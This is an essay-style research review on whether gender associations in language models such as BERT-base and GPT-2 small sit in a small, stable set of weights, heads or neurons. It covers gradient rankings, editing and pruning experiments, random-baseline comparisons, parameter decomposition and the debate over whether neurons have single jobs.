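If the top entries in BERT-base are each 100 times as large as a typical entry, they contribute only about 8% of the effect. They would have to be about 330 times as large to contribute half. Anyone with a trained decoder could calculate the real share in seconds, although the result would only be an estimate for small edits.

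Researchers could test the located weights directly by applying only the top 1,000 entries of the update, at several strengths, and comparing the result with that of changing 1,000 random weights from the same matrices. They could then apply the update to everything except the top 1,000. If the full effect remains, those weights aren't needed for the edit.

An experiment that changes the located weights should measure names as well as pronouns. If the top 1,000 weights are all in the rows for "she" and "he", changing them could make the model write "he" after "Alice" without affecting the balance between female and male names.

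### How few weights are enough

The closest thing to a sufficiency test is the pruning ablation in the paper on the GRADIEND software, where Drechsel and Herbold also tested edits to the weights that remained after pruning. The edits targeted the choice between masculine and feminine articles in the German nominative. They still shifted the articles' probabilities unless the pruning was very aggressive, and with milder pruning the shift was often at least as large as with none.

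This is good evidence that an edit doesn't have to change the whole model. But even 1% of a model with 109 million weights is about 1.1 million weights, or 1,100 times as many as the top 1,000. The software's demonstration on English pronouns keeps 10% of BERT-base's weights before training and 1% of those afterwards. That leaves only about 110,000 weights, but some settings still raise the probability of the chosen pronouns.

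Two things make the ablation hard to interpret. Drechsel and Herbold chose the learning rate separately for each level of pruning, so larger changes to the remaining weights could make up for the missing ones. They also didn't report the effect of keeping random weights, so the ablation shows that a small fraction of the weights can be enough, but not that it has to be these particular weights.

Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, compared the weights they located with random weights. They fine-tuned two copies of BERT on Wikipedia sentences about men and women, one on sentences with stereotypical associations and the other on sentences with the gendered words swapped. They then pruned the smallest weights from each copy in stages. At fewer than 0.5% of positions, one copy had kept a weight and the other had not, and they edited the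 weights at these positions.

Their main edit moves the located weights of one model towards or away from those of the other:

$$\theta'_t = \theta_t + \alpha\,\bigl((\theta_r - \theta_t) \odot b\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_t$ contains the weights of the model being edited and $\theta_r$ those of the reference model. The mask $b$ is 1 for located weights and 0 for all others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. At $\alpha = 1$, the located weights take the reference model's values. A larger $\alpha$ moves them past those values, and a negative $\alpha$ moves them in the opposite direction.

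The edits changed the bias scores in the intended direction, usually with only a small rise in perplexity. Editing the same number of randomly chosen weights had little or no effect. This is probably the best evidence that a small set of individual weights can control measured gender bias, but it has several weaknesses.

The random edits were probably much smaller than the edits to located weights in most cases. A located weight is zero in one pruned model and not in the other, but fine-tuning may hardly have changed a random weight, in which case moving it to its value in the reference model would make almost no difference. The comparison is fairer for the edits that set weights to zero, since these don't depend on the difference between the models.

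Lutz and colleagues also introduced the bias themselves through fine-tuning, so their method may have found the weights that fine-tuning changed most easily, which may not be the ones that ordinary BERT uses. They also tested a third copy of BERT, fine-tuned on separate neutral text. They could change its bias when they used the stereotypical model as the reference, but the anti-stereotypical model gave mixed results.

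The located weights may also vary between seeds. Lutz and colleagues report a Jaccard index above 0.98 between the masks of remaining weights for different seeds. But with 30% of the weights pruned, two such masks can still differ at up to about 1.4% of positions, almost three times the difference between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical models. The high index therefore doesn't show that each seed locates the same weights.

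Chintam and colleagues had already tried a similar experiment with larger components in their 2023 study of GPT-2 small. For each of their methods, they fine-tuned only the ten attention heads it had located, using text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows the percentage improvement over the original model, and negative numbers mean it got worse. CrowS-Pairs compares more and less stereotypical sentences, and WinoBias uses sentences with two occupations and one pronoun.

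| Part of GPT-2 fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | −44.2 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | −12.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | −17.0 |
| Ten heads located by causal mediation analysis | 3.5 | 1.4 | −16.6 |
| Ten heads located by differentiable masking | 4.8 | 0.9 | −17.5 |

On CrowS-Pairs, fine-tuning the located heads clearly worked better than fine-tuning random ones. On WinoBias it worked slightly worse, and fine-tuning the whole model worked best. Fine-tuning the located heads harmed perplexity about as much as fine-tuning ten random heads, so it was no more specific. Changing fewer weights limited the damage, as it did with contrastive gradient unlearning.

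### Whether location predicts where editing works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that a successful edit confirms that researchers have found the right place. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly, and located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

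Hase and colleagues also used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Causal tracing explained 1.6% on its own, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, which left little variation in success to explain. But if edits succeed almost everywhere, a successful edit is not proof of where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and causal tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

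A gradient measures how the output responds to a change in a weight, whereas causal tracing identifies where activations carry information. A gradient ranking should therefore be a better guide than causal tracing to where a small edit will work. But because the ranking picks out weights whose change affects the output, a successful edit can't confirm that the model normally uses those weights to choose a pronoun.

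Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a more serious problem with comparisons to randomly chosen components. They used probes on Alpaca-7B to find 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to encode truthfulness. A standard edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and the same kind of edit to random heads was much less effective. By the usual standards, this would be strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those 16 heads.

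But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the located ones. They then tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five that could each match the effect of fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model. The original edit had made the located heads look special because it relied on the same activations used to select them.

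A random comparison for GRADIEND could fail in the same way. The learned update has small entries for most random weights, so applying those entries will do little. A fairer test would train a new update for the random set and compare it with one trained for the top 1,000. Stoehr and colleagues did something close to this with memorised paragraphs, giving random weights the same training as the located ones, and the random weights still failed. They might or might not fail for gender too. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, the located heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. These scores are the closest measure to a choice between "she" and "he" because they compare the probabilities of fixed answers.

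Changing only the intended behaviour is often the hardest test to pass. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) summarises a benchmark from the same year, in which Chang and colleagues trained selected neurons to store particular passages and checked whether different methods could find them. Integrated gradients and two pruning methods did well. However, when the researchers deleted the neurons that each method located, the model also lost other memorised text.

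Associations that are part of ordinary language may be harder to remove. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that memorised passages were hard to remove with integrated gradients when they resembled normal text. It also shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that gradient descent tends to find solutions in which memorised and general knowledge share the same mechanisms. The link between "Alice" and "she" is an ordinary part of English, so the weights behind it may well have other uses.

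Recent results on removing knowledge are mixed. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026) found that four methods for locating weights or features did no better than untargeted edits. In a model with 67 million weights, for instance, weak edits left the target facts intact and stronger ones hurt the model on related facts or general text. The random comparisons were incomplete, so the problem could be the edits rather than the locations.

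In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by deciding in advance where a model would store information. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly assigned to that group. The researchers could then check any method for locating the information against the known locations.

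Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it removed the details much more thoroughly. Accurate localisation can therefore improve an edit, although a successful edit is weak evidence that the localisation was accurate.

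The same design would work for gender. Researchers could teach a model the genders of invented names while letting only a chosen set of weights change, then check how many of those weights appear in GRADIEND's top 1,000. If many do, that would show that the ranking can find a gender association when its location is known. It wouldn't show where BERT stores the link between "Alice" and "she", because ordinary training doesn't confine that link to a chosen set of weights.

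## What consistent localisation would say about modularity

Suppose researchers repeat the search with new names, sentences and random seeds, and the top 1,000 weights for "she" and "he" hardly change. This would not be enough to show that the model has a separate part for gender. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Such a network might well produce a stable list, but so could one in which gender shares all its weights with everything else.

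### Four claims about a set of weights

Calling a set of weights a gender module combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few weights are involved | Edits restricted to the top-ranked weights | The remaining weights carry most of the effect |
| The same weights are involved each time | Overlap across names, wordings, corpora and seeds | Overlap no higher than for unrelated features |
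| They serve little else | Overlap with other features, and tests of other tasks after deleting the weights | Deleting them harms verb agreement as much as pronouns |
| They can be changed alone | Side effects of an edit | The edit can't change pronouns without changing other predictions |

One claim can hold without the others. GRADIEND's full update is evidence that an edit can change gender and little else, but it alters almost every weight, so it doesn't show that few weights are involved. The high overlap between rankings of weights for the same German articles is evidence of consistency, but it doesn't show what else those weights do.

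The claim that the weights serve little else is the hardest to establish, because the list of other things to test has no end. An older method at least tests it directly. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás and colleagues keep a trained network's weights fixed and learn a mask that is 1 for every weight to keep and 0 for every weight to delete:

$$w_i' = b_i\,w_i$$

The training rewards a mask for doing one task well and penalises it for keeping weights that the task doesn't need. To test whether only that task needs the surviving weights, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask, which deletes those weights and restores the rest. If the weights form an exclusive module, the network should fail at the original task and still do well on another. For gender, the inverted mask should leave a model that can choose between "is" and "are" but not between "she" and "he".

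A mask could find a way of doing the task that the intact model never uses, because choosing which of 100 million weights to keep is itself a kind of training. Inverting the mask helps check for this, since deleting weights that the model doesn't use should not harm its performance.

### Other reasons for a stable list

The simplest rival explanation is that some weights have large gradients on almost any text. Zhang and colleagues found a sign of this in GPT-2 small when they compared gradients for 100 prompts from the indirect object task. Gradients for the same prompt were the most similar, but those for different prompts also shared a common direction. They attribute this direction mainly to large gradients in the early layers and to the prompts' shared structure. A ranking dominated by such a direction would stay consistent under any change of names or wording.

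Rankings for unrelated features can help identify these weights. A model with random weights is another useful comparison because it has learned nothing about gender. If two gender rankings from this model also overlap heavily, the agreement comes from the architecture and the text.

A list can also be stable because its weights are tied to particular words. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely in prompts about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of a Gospel. A gradient ranking for "John" against another name could put this neuron's weights near the top for both subjects, but that agreement would reflect the shared word rather than knowledge of either subject. Similarly, weights that favour "she" over "he" could appear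 in every ranking without helping the model choose between "woman" and "man".

Drechsel and Herbold have already built the kind of data that could distinguish these possibilities, though for sentiment rather than gender. They took the ten most frequent positive and ten most frequent negative adjectives from tweets and trained GRADIEND on about 60% of each list. The encoder clearly separated the positive and negative words it had trained on. It also separated the unseen words, though less well, which suggests that it had learned something broader than a list of adjectives.

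A similar experiment for gender could train one GRADIEND on "she"/"he" and "woman"/"man", and another on "mother"/"father" and "queen"/"king". If their decoders shared many top weights outside the embedding matrix, ties to particular words would be a poor explanation for the overlap. The sentiment experiment tested only the encoder on new words, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of weights would carry over to new words.

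### A stable direction with no special weights

The most awkward possibility is that gender occupies a stable direction spread across the whole model. Such a direction has one number per weight, and some numbers will be larger than others. If every training run recovers the same direction, every run will also produce the same top 1,000 weights.

Suppose the entries of this direction follow a bell curve around zero. In a model with 109 million weights, the top 1,000 would then make up about 0.02% of the direction's squared length, and so contribute about 0.02% of the effect of a small edit along it. The overlap between runs would still be 100%, even though the listed weights contributed almost nothing to the effect.

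Overlap can mislead in the other direction too. Imagine a model with two weights and two scores, one for gender and one for grammatical number:

$$\text{gender} = w_1 + w_2, \qquad \text{number} = w_1 - w_2$$

Both weights matter equally for both scores, so the rankings for gender and number overlap completely. But adding 0.1 to both weights raises the gender score by 0.2 and leaves the number score unchanged. The two functions are separable even though they share every weight, because they depend on different combinations of the weights. High overlap between gender and an unrelated feature would therefore be evidence against the two using separate sets of weights, but not against every form of modularity.

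### Forty-five pairs of features in one model

Drechsel and Herbold ran the widest comparison of weight rankings that includes English gender, using a multilingual BERT. They trained GRADIEND on 45 pairs of classes and compared each pair's top 1,000 weights with those of every other pair. The features included "he" and "she", three racial groups, three religions, the German articles, five classes of English pronoun such as "I" and "we", and positive and negative sentiment.

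Related features often shared a fair number of top weights, while features from different families generally shared fewer. A modular model would produce roughly this pattern, but so would weights tied to particular words, since related features often use the same target words. The German transitions fit the second explanation particularly well, as those with the same articles overlapped more.

Race and religion were a partial exception, with more overlap than most pairs from different families. They share no target words, so these can't explain the overlap. The model may associate certain religions with certain racial groups, but the overlap could also arise because words such as "Asian" and "Muslim" fit similar gaps in similar sentences about groups of people. Testing an unrelated pair of group labels, such as two professions, would help distinguish these explanations.

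Drechsel and Herbold also used cross-encoding to see how encoders trained on one feature respond to others, and they summarise the results in a matrix:

$$M_{i,j} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_i|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}_i} s_G(i)\,\mu_G(j)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_i$ contains every GRADIEND trained to separate class $i$ from another class, and $\mu_G(j)$ is the average encoded value that $G$ gives to examples of class $j$. The factor $s_G(i)$ is +1 or −1, chosen so that class $i$ is positive in every GRADIEND. For example, a positive entry for "Muslim" and "Asian" means that encoders trained to separate Muslim from the other religions tend to put Asian examples on the Muslim side.

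That entry was indeed positive. Christian and Jewish aligned more with White, and Muslim was the only religion with a clearly negative association with sentiment. Drechsel and Herbold suggest that the model may encode Muslim in a racialised and comparatively negative way.

In some cases, "he" and "she" also aligned with masculine and feminine gender in German. Drechsel and Herbold propose that this might mean the model doesn't fully separate social gender from grammatical gender. But German nouns for people usually have the grammatical gender that matches the person, as in *der Vater* (the father) and *die Mutter* (the mother), so the encoder may be responding to men and women in the sentences rather than to grammar. Repeating the test with only nouns for objects, such as *Löffel* (spoon) and *Gabel* (fork), would remove this explanation.

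The English result also rests on less evidence than it might seem to. If "he" and "she" appear as classes in only one pair, their rows in the matrix contain the same numbers with opposite signs. An encoder also gives every gradient a value between −1 and +1, so even an encoder with no connection to German would put masculine on the "he" side about half the time.

Without null controls, all these patterns remain hypotheses. Drechsel and Herbold's matrix varied little between seeds, but they note that this doesn't replace a null comparison. An encoder can respond to an irrelevant feature the same way every time. The link between English pronouns and German gender also comes from the encoders, so it is not evidence of overlap in the top 1,000.

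### Gender among twelve tasks

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing what else the gender units do. They applied spectral circuit analysis to 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and measured how much the main gradient directions for each pair of tasks overlapped in each attention head and MLP matrix. They multiplied each overlap by the geometric mean of the unit's importance for the two tasks, so a unit had to matter for both to count as shared.

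The two gender tasks, in which the model predicts a pronoun after an occupation or a name, clustered together. Zhang and colleagues call the cluster "Gendered Coreference", but it also includes a task that requires no pronoun, in which the model predicts a famous person's profession, as in "From an early age, Hegel aspired to become a". The cluster could therefore reflect sentences about people as much as gender. In Pythia-160M, the two gender tasks stayed together without the profession task.

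A cluster of tasks might still depend on units that serve many other purposes. To test this, Zhang and colleagues restricted the vectors inside GPT-2 small to directions associated with a chosen set of units, and measured how much the correct word's score rose relative to the wrong word's. The table shows this rise for some of the sets.

| Set of units | Number of units | Occupation and pronoun | Name and pronoun | "Is" or "are" | Capital and country |
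|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all tasks | 9 | 4.51 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 1.47 |
| Specialised for verb agreement | 2 | 2.20 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Specialised for comparing numbers | 2 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Specialised for countries | 1 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Random | 22 | −1.63 | −0.61 | −0.43 | −0.78 |

The unit for countries comes closest to a module. It raises the score on the capital task and on a similar task about people's citizenship, and changes every other score by 0.11 or less. No unit is as specific to the gender tasks. Nine attention heads in the first three layers have the largest effect on those tasks, but they also raise the score on all ten other tasks. The heads for verb agreement have the next largest effect on the gender tasks.

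The occupation task's score seems to change a lot under any intervention, so the figure of 4.51 doesn't mean that the shared heads matter more for gender than for anything else. Even intervening on random units changes the occupation score about 2.7 times as much as the name score, and for the shared heads the ratio is about 2.5.

Comparisons with random sets of the same size account for this difference in scale and still support a link between agreement and gender. Zhang and colleagues report that the agreement heads' effect was 25 standard deviations above the random average on the occupation task and 60 on the name task, compared with between 4 and 9 on the agreement tasks themselves. They suggest that the heads the model uses to connect a verb to its subject also connect a pronoun to the person it refers to. This is plausible, since both tasks require information about an earlier noun.

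Their account of the experiment isn't entirely consistent, however. The figures in standard deviations refer to four heads, but the results by set list two. They also say in one place that the intervention restricts the model to certain directions and in another that it ablates those directions, which is the opposite.

In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small has no circuit dedicated to pronouns. They had already assigned the ten most important units for the tasks in the gender cluster to agreement, numerical comparison, countries or all tasks, and none to the gender family.

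Their classification may have made this result more likely. In their study of how the labels depend on the cutoffs, the only families were numerical comparison and verb agreement, so no unit could receive a gender label. Some of their other analyses must have used more families, because one set of units is specialised for countries. But a fair search for a gender circuit would have to include gender as a family on the same terms as the others, and then test the set it found. The number of shared units also depends on the cutoff. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the main threshold by 20%, 36 of the 168 units changed labels.

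In Pythia-160M, by contrast, the nine shared units raised the occupation score by only 0.96, while 22 random units raised it by 2.12. Three units associated with agreement lowered it by 1.64. The link between gender and agreement may therefore be specific to GPT-2 small, or the method may work poorly in Pythia, where the gradients are noisier.

Even a clear result for heads wouldn't settle whether the weights are modular, since one head could help with both agreement and gender through different entries of its matrices.

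### Looking for components instead of weights

If functions correspond to combinations of weights, researchers need a way to find those combinations. Parameter decomposition tries to do this by splitting a model's weights into components that add up to the original. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

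$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\,v_c^\top$$

Each term multiplies a column of numbers $u_c$ by a row of numbers $v_c$. It responds to one input pattern, given by $v_c$, and adds one pattern, given by $u_c$, to the output. A single term can involve every entry of the matrix, so no individual weight has to stand out. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns.

Many sums of this kind are possible, so Bushnaq and colleagues add further requirements. As few components as possible should matter for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. It must also be possible to remove the components that don't matter for an input, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

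That last condition is strict because removing components together can hide their individual effects. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score for "she" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they look irrelevant, but removing only one has a large effect. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, requires partial removal in any combination to rule out false solutions, and tests random combinations in a small artificial model. VPD instead searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

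Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Most of the components they found in attention layers spanned several heads. If gender works the same way, rankings of heads would split one mechanism into pieces, and rankings of single weights would split it into many more. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model chooses gendered possessive pronouns, and changed its predictions about emotions by editing components by hand.

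This is probably the most promising approach to modularity in weights, but it assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues say they take this for granted, and they note that whether a realistic network has true underlying mechanisms at all is a philosophical question. Nothing guarantees that a good decomposition exists, so finding one would support the assumption. So far the evidence comes from a model about half the size of GPT-2 small.

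Gradients could be combined with such a decomposition. If $D$ is the gradient difference for a weight matrix, then

$$\text{score}_c = \left|\,u_c^\top D\,v_c\,\right|$$

estimates how much deleting component $c$ would change the preference between "she" and "he". It is gradient times weight, added up over the whole component before taking the absolute value. Researchers could then check whether the same few components rank highest with other names and corpora, and whether those components also rank highly for "is" and "are". A positive answer to the first question and a negative one to the second would be much better evidence for a gender module than overlap between lists of single weights.

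### Whether neurons have one main job

Neurons are another candidate for the natural parts of a model, though in 2023 they were usually considered a poor one. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network has too few neurons to represent each concept separately, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

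In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the researchers behind this early work, rejected that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures are offshoots of an original function. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

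Other recent work supports parts of this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

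Critics dispute both the evidence and its significance. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees with Cammarata. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

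How a neuron's job is defined matters a great deal for gender. The "John" neuron has one job if judged by its output, but at least two if judged by its input. A neuron that favours "she" after both "Alice" and "nurse" would also have one job by its output, even though it combines factual gender with a stereotype. Switching off that neuron couldn't remove the stereotype while keeping the factual gender.

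A job may need many neurons even if each neuron has only one job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. These figures cover all the work that goes into a prediction, so choosing a pronoun could involve far fewer neurons.

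Evidence about editing is also mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models with selected neurons about as well as with trained methods. But most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it. An edit that stops a model from writing "she" could similarly leave the underlying association in place.

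In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into components that people can understand, partly because current safety work needs results sooner. This change in priorities leaves open whether models have such components.

The debate suggests a simple test for gradient rankings. If neurons are the natural units and a few of them specialise in gender, the top-ranked weights should cluster in those neurons. BERT-base has 36,864 MLP neurons, and 1,000 weights chosen at random from its MLP matrices would include only about 14 pairs from the same neuron, so hundreds of top-ranked weights in a handful of neurons would be easy to recognise. Researchers could then switch off those neurons and test the model on pronouns, verb agreement and general text. This would test for a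 gender module more directly than measuring overlap again.
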